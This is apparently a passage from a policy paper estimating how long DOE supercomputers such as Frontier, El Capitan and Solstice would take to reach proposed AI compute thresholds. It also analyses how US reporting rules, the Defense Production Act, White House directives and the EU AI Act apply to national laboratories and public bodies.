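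The best public measurements of utilization on a DOE supercomputer are now rather old. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023), Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge reached 38 percent of peak speed with a model of 22 billion parameters, 36 percent with 175 billion and 32 percent with a trillion. They used at most 3,072 GPUs, about 8 percent of the machine. Utilization might be lower in a run on all of Frontier, because more chips would have to exchange data and more of them would fail during the run. Better software could raise it. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent for H100 chips at 8-bit precision, which they call realistic but optimistic.

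The times below assume 35 percent utilization at 16-bit precision, with the whole machine working on a single model.

| Training compute | Frontier | El Capitan | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 days | 18 hours | 32 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 days | 8 days | 13 days | 32 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 230 days | 76 days | 132 days | 13 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.3 years | 2.1 years | 3.6 years | 132 days |

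Utilization affects these results less than the choice of machine does. Frontier would need 251 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 32 percent utilization and 161 days at 50 percent. Training in 8-bit precision could halve the times for the three newer machines if utilization did not fall.

The assumption that one project gets the whole machine matters more. Many research groups share Frontier, and El Capitan exists mainly for nuclear weapons work. To train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, NNSA would have to stop nearly everything else on El Capitan for two and a half months. It could do so in an emergency but is unlikely to for an ordinary research project. A week-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP is more plausible.

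A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about a month on Oak Ridge's Frontier, with the 3,072 GPUs that Dash and colleagues used and the 32 percent utilization they measured for their largest model. It would need no special arrangement, so the Scher cap would restrict a large but fairly ordinary project on a machine that has been running for years. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have no practical effect on Frontier or El Capitan, and even Solstice would need more than four months to reach it.

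### Solstice, Mission and Vision

The Department of Energy announced the Solstice and Equinox supercomputers in October 2025. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) says researchers will use them to train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science". It says construction for Equinox would begin immediately, with delivery in 2026, but gives no date for Solstice. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026.

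It isn't clear that Equinox met that date. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems*, an undated web page, describes both machines as "in the planning stages". Equinox is planned for Argonne's existing computing building, while Solstice is much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes Solstice as the project's second phase, with a 200-megawatt power supply. The two-week estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP therefore applies to a machine that may be years away.

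DOE also might not have all of Solstice to itself. The department describes a partnership in which government and industry share the investment and the computing power. If companies used half the machine, DOE would need almost four weeks for the same run. Shared ownership would also complicate any rule that places duties on a cluster's owner.

The two Los Alamos machines, Mission and Vision, have firmer dates. In July 2026, the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) put full deployment in 2027 and 2028. A first processor server was due at the laboratory in summer 2026 for testing. Both machines will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, the generation after Blackwell. NNSA intends the platform for conventional simulation and AI agents. The announcement gives no GPU counts, so nobody outside the project can work out how long either machine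 would take to reach a compute threshold.

Oak Ridge has moved faster. Its AMD-based Lux system, the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, was live by November 2026, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026).

### How the laboratories compare with private companies

Private companies have far more AI hardware than the national laboratories. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported in September that SpaceXAI was approaching a total of 1.44 million GPUs. That is about 32 times the number of chips in El Capitan and 14 times the number planned for Solstice.

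SpaceXAI's GPUs are of different generations and not all in one cluster, so the fleet's training speed is uncertain. If every chip were only as fast as an H100, and all of them could work on one model at 35 percent utilization, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 56 hours. If every chip were as fast as those planned for Solstice, they would need 22 hours. No company would devote its whole fleet to one run, but the comparison shows roughly how different the scales are.

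Leading developers rarely publish the training compute of their newest models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take more than a year on El Capitan and about 66 days on Solstice. Ansari (2026) says in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. If that pace held after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would be around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Solstice would need almost a year and a half to match them. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that national laboratories are well behind the largest companies and would stay behind even with Solstice.

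If a cap stopped private companies at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted government machines, El Capitan would be fast enough to train a model with more compute than any company could legally use.

### Limits on cluster speed

Whether a machine exceeds a limit on cluster speed depends on which peak speed regulators use.

The 2023 executive order set its cluster threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. It counted both integer and floating-point operations and specified no precision. Frontier falls below the threshold on any measure, and Solstice would exceed it even at 16 bits. El Capitan reaches 44 percent of the threshold at 16 bits and 87 percent at 8 bits, but exceeds it by about 75 percent at 8 bits with sparsity.

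NNSA could reasonably have argued that El Capitan fell below the threshold, because the order referred to a cluster's maximum capacity "for training AI" and developers seldom use 8-bit sparsity to train large models. But a regulator who used the highest number on AMD's specification sheet would have placed it above the threshold. Equinox is even closer to the threshold, because its 8-bit peak with sparsity would be almost exactly 10²⁰.

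The ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* has the same problem. Frontier and El Capitan are both well under that limit at 64-bit precision, but at 16 bits Frontier exceeds it by about 40 percent and El Capitan by a factor of four. If the ban applied to public machines and used 16-bit speeds, DOE would have to shut down or break up two of its most important scientific computers because of 16-bit work they might never do.

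Scher and colleagues define their unit more carefully. They rate an H100 at 15,824 on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. El Capitan's chips do twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, but each counts for half as much, so the total stays the same. The scale excludes speedups from sparsity. By this measure, Frontier equals about 14,600 H100s, El Capitan 44,200 and Solstice 253,000.

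All three supercomputers are so far above the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents that the numerical precision used to count their computing power makes no difference. The threshold also applies to memory, where it equals 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Three of El Capitan's more than 11,000 four-chip nodes would exceed that. A laboratory couldn't avoid monitoring by splitting a machine into small partitions, because chips in the same place count as one cluster.

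Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring of training begins, and two years to reach the 10²⁴ cap. They wanted to make illegal training on undeclared hardware impractically slow.

### Precision in the count of training compute

Precision also affects limits on total training compute. Most proposals count operations without saying how many bits each one uses. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers might finish sooner, but the number of operations would stay about the same.

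Scher and colleagues count either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a company's 8-bit and 4-bit operations count in full. Training in higher precision could raise a laboratory's count. If regulators converted operations in proportion to the number of bits, as the hardware scale does, each 64-bit operation would count as four. A model trained entirely in 64-bit arithmetic would then reach the 10²⁴ cap after only 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

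Giving higher-precision operations more weight would mostly affect science. Researchers who train models to predict the forces between atoms, for example, sometimes use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers because small errors in the forces spoil the simulations that use them. The extra precision doesn't make such a model more dangerous in any obvious way. The drafters could avoid penalizing this work by giving operations no extra weight for precision above 16 bits.

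### When a simulation counts as training

A nuclear weapons simulation calculates how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure. It doesn't adjust an AI model's parameters, so it isn't a training run under any of these proposals. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters, which excludes a simulation even if it takes 10²⁵ operations.

The boundary is harder to draw when researchers combine simulation and AI. They often run a slow, accurate simulation many times and train a neural network to imitate it. The finished network gives approximate answers much faster. Most of the computation may go into the simulations and only a small part into training.

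Keep the Future Human would probably count both the training run and the simulations that produced its data. Its definition of training compute covers every computation that could have changed the model's output, including those used to prepare the training data. It excludes earlier computation only where a person has significantly changed the input. A physicist who designs the simulation and selects the results might meet that condition, but the appendix doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough.

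If the simulations do count, even a small model could have a large compute total. At its Top500 speed, El Capitan would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 64 days. A neural network trained on the results would exceed Aguirre's registration threshold, even if the training took only an hour. Real simulations usually run far below the Top500 speed, and at 5 percent of it, the same number of operations would take three and a half years. A laboratory with a large archive of old simulations could already have the data, however. Reaching the 10²⁷ cap this way would take more than 17 years even at Top500 speed.

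Aguirre has good reason to use a broad definition, because a company could otherwise use a very large model to write training data for a smaller one and report only the smaller run. His appendix counts the larger model's training in such cases. But physical simulations don't pass on the abilities of a more powerful AI, so counting them does little to help regulators judge what the new model can do. A rule could count data produced by AI models but not data from conventional simulations.

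Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU start more narrowly, by counting all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in the deployed model and then allowing specific exclusions. Whether a simulation contributes "directly" would depend on how closely it is tied to training. An archive of old fusion simulations contributes fairly indirectly.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to control the plasma in a fusion device. The model tries an action in a simulator, the simulator calculates the result, and the training software adjusts the model. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of training, but they don't say whether the simulator's arithmetic counts. A strict regulator could count it, and multiply it by four if the simulator uses 64-bit numbers.

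### The lower threshold for biological models

The 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or the amino acids in proteins, and 10²⁶ for other models. At 35 percent utilization, Frontier could reach the lower threshold in 5.5 hours and El Capitan in less than two. The 3,072 GPUs used in the Oak Ridge tests would take about three days.

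Developers outside government have already trained models well above the threshold. The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, trained Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA data. The parameter formula puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 22 times the threshold. A laboratory could also exceed the threshold without an unusually ambitious project.

For a laboratory, whether the lower threshold applied could depend on the word "primarily" in the order. A model trained on DNA alone would be reportable at 10²³ operations, but one trained mostly on scientific text, with some DNA, could use a thousand times as much compute before reaching the general threshold. Because the order also referred to sequence data rather than biological data in general, developers of a model trained on three-dimensional molecular structures could have argued that the lower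 threshold didn't apply, even if the model was useful for designing proteins.

### Telling simulation from AI training

An inspector at a weapons laboratory would need to confirm that a machine was running simulations without learning what they were about. Ansari notes that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulations, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way. A meter that counted operations on each chip would also fail to distinguish them, so a long simulation could use up an allowance meant for AI.

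Other signals are more informative. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using data such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use. Those tests took place in cooperative conditions. Researchers haven't systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate attempts to disguise training as simulation, which a state hiding a project would have a strong reason to make. Jobs that mix simulation and training would probably be harder to classify even without deception.

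The Scher treaty would let its inspectorate restrict the precision of chips to separate AI from other work. A weapons laboratory could keep its 64-bit arithmetic and lose the faster 16-bit and 8-bit modes. El Capitan's chips have strong 64-bit hardware, so the restriction would slow its AI training by only a factor of about eight, assuming the same utilization. It could still perform 10²⁴ operations in six days. Solstice's Blackwell chips are much weaker at 64 bits, so the same restriction would slow its training by a factor of more than 50.

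The restriction would also interfere with legitimate science, because some simulation codes use lower precision where they can and others run neural networks partway through a calculation. The treaty's other option, slowing the connections between chips, is meant to prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. It would suit supercomputers poorly because large simulations also need fast connections.

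## The 2023 US reporting rule and its limitation to companies

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department began requiring AI companies to report on their largest models and computing clusters under section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden had signed three months earlier. The order set reporting thresholds but no caps or licenses. Its requirements applied to companies that trained large models. They could also have covered the contractors that run most national laboratories, but almost certainly did not cover the Department of Energy itself.

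### What section 4.2 required

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to impose two duties. The first, in part (a)(i), applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and could help someone do serious harm, for example by making it easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons.

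These companies had to tell the government about any training under way or planned, and how they secured it physically and digitally. They had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how the companies protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or behave dangerously.

Part (a)(ii) concerned hardware and had broader wording. It applied to "Companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that possessed, were buying or were building a very large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

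The order set interim thresholds that applied until Commerce defined its own: 10²⁶ operations for most models, 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences, and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster in a single data center. Commerce had to consult the Secretary of Energy, among others, before changing these numbers, so DOE could advise on which private models would be reportable.

Most of the order instructed federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the order as applying mainly to government. The order told DOE to build tools for testing whether AI models could contribute to nuclear, chemical and biological threats, and to use its own computers to build foundation models for science, energy and national security. It did not require compute reports for the work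 on foundation models.

Under section 4.2, American cloud companies would also have had to report any foreign person who rented their computers for a very large training run. That might have included foreign state institutes, in which case the order would have covered training by some foreign governments more clearly than training by the US government.

### Whether a national laboratory is an "entity"

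A national laboratory usually has no legal existence apart from the government that owns it and the contractor that runs it. Oak Ridge's contractor, UT-Battelle, is clearly a company. It is less clear that UT-Battelle "possesses" a supercomputer that DOE owns, but in law possession often means physical control, which the contractor has. The operators of Argonne, Oak Ridge and the weapons laboratories therefore fit part (a)(ii) fairly well. So does the University of California, which runs Lawrence Berkeley, although it is not clearly a "company" under part (a)(i).

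Whether DOE itself must report depends on how broadly "entities" is read. The order's definition of commercially available information mentions "governmental or non-governmental entities", so entities are not necessarily private. But the order also defines "agency" and uses it throughout for federal bodies, so "agencies" would have been the obvious word if DOE and the Pentagon were meant to report their clusters. A larger obstacle to including them is that the order requires Commerce to act in accordance with the Defense Production Act.

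### The Defense Production Act and the word "person"

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to give the president control over industrial production during the Korean War. Presidents have since used it to help build the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and to supply ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Section 4.2 relied on the president's power under the Act to gather information. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4555, the president may demand reports from "any person", inspect their records and premises, and question them under oath. Anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

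The Act's definition of a person, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4552. Definitions*, lists individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, other organized groups, and "any State or local government or agency thereof". It does not list federal departments.

The definition uses "includes", so the list may not be complete. But Congress evidently had governments in mind and mentioned only state and local ones. In *Return Mail*, the Supreme Court applied a presumption that "person" excludes the federal government unless the law indicates otherwise, which also supports reading the definition to exclude it. Congress has used broader wording elsewhere, as in a federal energy statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 6202*, under which a person can be "the government and any agency of the United States".

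Other parts of the Act suggest that DOE is not a "person" under it. Before using the power, the government must make sure no federal agency already has adequate data, so Congress apparently expected agencies to supply information without compulsion. The Act also puts the Attorney General in control of all litigation under it, so if Commerce took DOE to court for ignoring a survey, the Attorney General would be responsible for both sides of the case.

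Commerce's own regulations complicate this reading. The eCFR's *§ 702.6 Definitions*, part of Commerce's general rules for surveys under the Act, defines "person" to include the US government and its departments. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the surveys for Commerce, issued these rules in 2015, it said that it collects information from "government sources" as well as private ones. But a department cannot widen an act of Congress by regulation, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The definition is probably more useful for asking other departments to cooperate than for forcing them to.

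Commerce therefore probably couldn't have compelled DOE to report, whatever "entities" meant in the order. It had much more power over the laboratories' contractors. The Act defines a "defense contractor" as any person who contracts with the United States to supply materials or perform services for national defense, which describes Livermore's operator well. The University of California would count as a person, whether as a corporation or a state body. Of DOE's 17 laboratories, only the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees run, would have had no operating contractor for Commerce to ask.

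Critics doubted that the Act supported the reporting rule even for private companies. Mehra (2025) argued in *Executive Orders on AI* that Congress granted the Act's powers to secure supplies of critical goods, and that AI was not in short supply. Mehra also argued that the order's concerns about fraud, bias and lost jobs had too little to do with national defense. A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear authorization from Congress for actions of great economic or political significance.

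Mehra has a point about the order's broad aims. But the Act expressly allows the president to collect information for studies of how well American industry can support national defense, and Commerce relied on that clause. Mehra would accept a disclosure rule concretely tied to defense capabilities and specific threats. By that standard, Commerce could more easily justify questions about a weapons model at Livermore than about a commercial chatbot.

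Most of the Act expires unless Congress periodically renews it, and Congress let it lapse in 1990. The power to demand reports would continue for two years after the Act stopped being in effect.

### Commerce's proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as likely developers of large models. BIS then proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11.

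The rule would have required any "covered U.S. person" to notify BIS by email every quarter if it carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would have replied with questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer. A developer whose activity had ended would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

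A covered U.S. person could be a citizen or permanent resident, any individual located in the country, or an entity "organized under the laws of the United States" or of a jurisdiction within it. The wording closely resembles the definition of a "U.S. person" in BIS's export control rules. BIS also defined "company" broadly enough to include nonprofit organizations, universities and "research centers". These definitions would have removed most of the doubt about whether laboratory contractors, including the University of California, were covered.

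No clause in the proposal required federal agencies to report or exempted them. Someone could argue that DOE is an entity organized under the laws of the United States, because Congress created it by statute. On an equally literal reading, a federal scientist who started a large training run would have to report it personally, as a US citizen. But the drafters at BIS don't seem to have had DOE in mind. The same part of BIS's regulations already had a definition that mentioned federal departments, and BIS wrote a different one for AI. It also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies.

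BIS also changed the cluster threshold. It kept the computing speed of 10²⁰ operations per second but excluded sparsity, which would have put El Capitan below the limit even at 8-bit precision, though Solstice would still have exceeded it. BIS also raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. El Capitan's network links run at 200 gigabits per second each, so it might also have fallen below this minimum, depending on whether BIS counted one link or all four on each node.

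The new definition no longer required all the machines to be in a single data center. This could have mattered for the Genesis Mission, which aims to connect the computers of several laboratories, although BIS would have had to decide whether the links between sites counted as data center networking. BIS would have used a separate survey for biological models, which are the laboratory models most likely to exceed a threshold.

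BIS never adopted the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed it as unfinished that November. In mid-2026 the eCFR's *Title 15 Commerce and Foreign Trade* still had no section 702.7, where the rule would have gone.

### A contractor trains a large model at Argonne

Suppose Solstice exists, DOE owns all of it, and UChicago Argonne, LLC, the company that operates the laboratory, uses Solstice to train a general scientific model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 35 percent utilization, the run would take a little under four weeks. The relevant texts would apply differently to the company and the department.

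| Text | UChicago Argonne, LLC | DOE |
|---|---|---|
| Order, part (a)(i), on models | Covered as a company, if this is a dual-use foundation model | Not a company |
| Order, part (a)(ii), on clusters | Covered, because it possesses the machine | Possibly an "entity", but probably not covered |
| Defense Production Act | A person, and probably a defense contractor | Probably not a person |
| Commerce's existing survey rules | A person | A person by definition, perhaps without support in the Act |
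| Commerce's 2024 proposal | A covered U.S. person | Probably not covered |

A model trained only on data from fusion experiments might have been exempt, because the order's definition required broad training data. But the interim threshold applied to "any model" above 10²⁶ operations, and the 2024 proposal covered any AI training run of that size, so reporting would have been the safer choice for the contractor.

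Under *15 CFR Part 702*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not send a survey that duplicates adequate data already available to it from a federal source. DOE would know a good deal about the training run because it would own the machine and set the goals of the work. If DOE shared that information with Commerce, the contractor might have nothing left to report.

If DOE refused to share the data, they would be unavailable to BIS, which could then turn to the contractor, UChicago Argonne. The company would then face incompatible demands from two parts of the same government. BIS could issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it, while DOE could instruct the company not to disclose the data.

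Classification would make this worse at a weapons laboratory. BIS promised to keep survey answers confidential, but that protection covers business secrets and does not authorize anyone to send nuclear weapons information by email. Under BIS's rules, a private nondisclosure agreement does not excuse a failure to answer a survey, but the rules have no comparable provision on classified information. They allow exemptions where "extenuating circumstances" make a response impractical, and Livermore's operator would almost certainly have asked for one.

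Whether the run had to be reported also depends on who does the training. A private company that rented time on Solstice for the same run would have been the developer and would have had to report. If federal employees had trained the model at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, no company would have been involved.

### Rules for the government's own AI

The White House regulated federal agencies' AI through internal directives, which mostly covered how agencies use AI. A model's training compute did not trigger the directives' safeguards.

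The main civilian rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its March 2024 memo, M-24-10, required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI uses and apply minimum safeguards to systems that could affect people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept the officers and inventories and applied safeguards to "high-impact" uses. M-25-21 was still current in June 2026, when the White House cited it as a model for other rules.

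M-25-21 requires extra safeguards when an agency uses even a small model to decide who receives benefits. A laboratory's enormous model of materials would need them only if an agency put it to a high-impact use.

Both memos exclude national security systems, which are roughly the information systems that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. The OMB rules would therefore cover open research on Frontier but not classified weapons work on El Capitan. Executive Order 13960, from Trump's first term, has a similar exclusion and also exempts AI research and development, which is most of what a national laboratory does with AI.

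President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024, covered part of what the OMB memos left out. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI in national security systems, such as removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments and inventories for other sensitive uses. The memorandum also directed DOE to test frontier-scale training on linked computers and data, but didn't require it to report training runs above a set size.

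Neither the memorandum nor the framework remains in force. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance" in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum favors commercial and open-source AI but lets agencies develop their own where commercial products are unsuitable for security or mission reasons. It also gave officials 90 days to write a plan for more computing power, including secure facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale".

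A policy on AI use in national security systems, with its own reporting requirements, was due in the same period. That policy could require agencies to report their training runs, but the memorandum does not call for this. A classified annex was also due, so some of the rules may be secret.

NSPM-11 would also conflict with several compute-cap proposals because it directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the military depends on. The remote chip controls in *Keep the Future Human* would be hard to reconcile with that instruction, and the rival-held kill switches in Plan A would directly contradict it.

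### Federal policy since January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden issued it. The revocation ended the order's instruction to Commerce but left the underlying legal powers in place, because the Defense Production Act and BIS's survey rules do not depend on the order. A later administration could issue another survey without new legislation, as long as the Act's reporting power was still in effect.

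Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, takes a voluntary approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that officials were to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and use it to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

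This order does not require the government to report its own training. A laboratory contractor could perhaps volunteer as a developer, but the review takes place before a planned release, and a classified model might never be released. The order does require agencies to strengthen the cybersecurity of their networks. The order's test depends on what a model can do, so a small but capable model could qualify while a much larger one that was poor at hacking did not.

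The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary system could have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that the administration has compelled a developer at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### Whether the president could simply order agencies to report

Section 4.2 was meant to tell the government what private companies were doing, so its omission of federal agencies is arguably not a loophole. The president can order departments to report on their own work without a statute. Under the Constitution, the president can also require written opinions from department heads. An order to list every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would take a paragraph, and DOE could answer much of it from its records of machine time.

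This reply is mostly right legally, but in practice the president has to know what to ask for and then use the answer. The Genesis Mission order requires an annual report from DOE, but the report need not mention the size of training runs. NSPM-11 requires agency heads to tell two White House advisers within 30 days if they grant a company a waiver from its contracting rules, but it sets no similar deadline for an agency that starts training a very large model. Both orders show that a White House can impose detailed reporting on departments when it wants to.

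Classification is a manageable problem for a report to the president, who can receive secret information through existing channels. It is a bigger problem for the officials who would have to compare reports from different agencies, because intelligence programs often limit access to a short list of people, and an AI specialist at the White House may not be on it. If each agency reported only to its own overseers, there might be nobody with a total for the whole government.

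Competition between departments could also weaken the system. DOE, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies all want computing power and money for AI, and a department could lose both if a report drew attention to a risky project it sponsored. Commerce would be a poor enforcer, since it cannot fine another department and would need White House support in any dispute. An office close to the president would be more likely to get complete answers, but it would share the president's interest in the success of the programs it was checking.

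The most serious weakness is the lack of outside scrutiny. Companies' reports under section 4.2 were confidential, but they went to someone other than the developer. If DOE reported to the White House, the same executive branch would be training the model, judging its risks and deciding whether anyone else should know. Courts would offer little help, because NSPM-11, like most such directives, creates no rights that an outsider can enforce. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, makes a related criticism, accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

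Presidential orders are also easy to reverse. National Security Memorandum 25 lasted less than 20 months, and a president could revoke a reporting order for federal training just as quickly, perhaps without public notice if the order was classified. Congress could make the reporting requirement more durable by writing it into law and having agencies send the reports to the intelligence and armed services committees, which already handle classified information.

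## Public bodies, defense and research under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach to the 2023 US reporting rule. It expressly binds public bodies, but most of its duties depend on releasing a model rather than training one. A state institute can have the same duties as a company if it publishes a large language model, but may have none if it keeps the model for its own research.

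### When a public body is a provider

The Act places its main duties on a model's "provider". The current text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as a person, company, "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Recital 23 in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) extends this to the EU's own institutions.

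This definition would avoid much of the uncertainty about contractor-operated laboratories in the US. If DOE had UT-Battelle train a model and then released it in the EU under its own name, DOE would be the provider. Providers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it and must usually appoint a representative in the EU. The Act exempts foreign public authorities only for certain police and judicial cooperation, so its drafters apparently expected it to cover them otherwise. The EU could still have difficulty collecting a fine from the US government.

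A public body may be able to avoid the Act's obligations for model providers if it does not supply its models commercially. A provider places a model on the market only if it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity", although free supply can count as commercial. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product law, this depends partly on how regularly an organization supplies products and what it intends, and nonprofits can act commercially. A national institute that regularly publishes models for businesses to build on would probably be acting commercially, while a physics group that posts a single model alongside a paper has a better argument that it is not.

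The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count some internal uses as placing a model on the market, namely those that are essential to a service for outsiders or that affect people's rights. A benefits agency that trained a language model to help decide claims could therefore become a provider without releasing the model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

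### The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Many scientific models do not meet this test. For example, the Commission says a model of weather or physical systems trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is outside the rules if it can do only that task. The DNA model Evo 2 would probably be outside them too, although it far exceeded the US order's threshold for biological models.

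If a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before pre-training starts, so a notification may be due before training is complete. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

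This is a reporting threshold with safety duties attached, and the Act has no cap on training compute or cluster size.

A provider can try to show that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not exempt a model because of its safeguards, though it accepts that the standard for "most advanced" rises over time. The provider of a public model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP might now have a fairly good case, since the largest private runs probably use hundreds of times as much compute.

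For this threshold, the Commission counts essentially all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. Generating private synthetic data counts even if the developer later discards it. The Commission excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data. Operations count equally at any numerical precision, and the Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30 percent.

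The guidelines discuss data generated by AI models but not data from physical simulations. Under the general rule, a laboratory that used simulation results to train a general-purpose model might have to count the compute used for those simulations. It could probably leave that compute out if it had published the results.

The Commission is more lenient when a laboratory adapts another developer's model. The laboratory normally becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For gpt-oss-120B, that threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 17 times the limit for such work in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

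### Models trained by several institutions

When several organizations train a model together, the Commission usually considers the project's coordinator to be the provider, but it decides case by case and may choose the consortium itself. A supercomputing center that only supplied machine time would not normally be the provider.

A university could therefore be responsible for a model trained on a machine it does not control, by people it does not employ. It would need its partners' records of compute and training data to meet its duties, so the partners would be wise to agree on access to those records before training starts.

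### The exclusions for defense and research

Article 2 of the Act has separate exclusions for defense, science and work before release. They differ in whether they mention AI models or only AI systems. A model is the trained network, while a system is a usable product built around it, such as a chatbot or a targeting tool.

| Excluded activity | Mentions systems | Mentions models | Main condition |
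|---|---|---|---|
| Military, defense and national security | Yes | No | The purpose must be exclusively one of these |
| Scientific research and development | Yes | Yes | Research must be the sole purpose |
| Research, testing and development before release | Yes | Yes | Ends when the model or system goes on the market or into service; does not cover real-world testing |

The defense exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private company does the work, but the system's purpose must be "exclusively" defense. Under Recital 24, a system supplied to both the army and the police falls within the Act and its provider must comply, although the army's own use remains excluded. A rescue service that borrows a purely military system during a flood must make sure the system complies for that use, even if the loan is temporary. An army that uses a civilian product for defense does not come under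 the Act by doing so.

The AI Act's defense exclusion does not mention models, so the Act could still apply to a general-purpose model that a company develops solely for a defense ministry and copies onto the ministry's servers. The Commission lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as a way of placing it on the market.

Another sentence in Article 2 protects member states' powers over national security, regardless of whom they entrust with the work. That probably covers an intelligence contractor, but it less clearly covers ordinary military work. Slightly clearer wording would have avoided the question, but a court still seems unlikely to make a company notify the European Commission of a secret military model, especially since the EU treaties let member states withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

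The science exclusion exempts systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of research and development. Recital 25 clarifies that other AI systems do not become exempt just because researchers use them. The Act therefore still applies to a general chatbot used by chemists, but not to a model built and used only to study chemical reactions.

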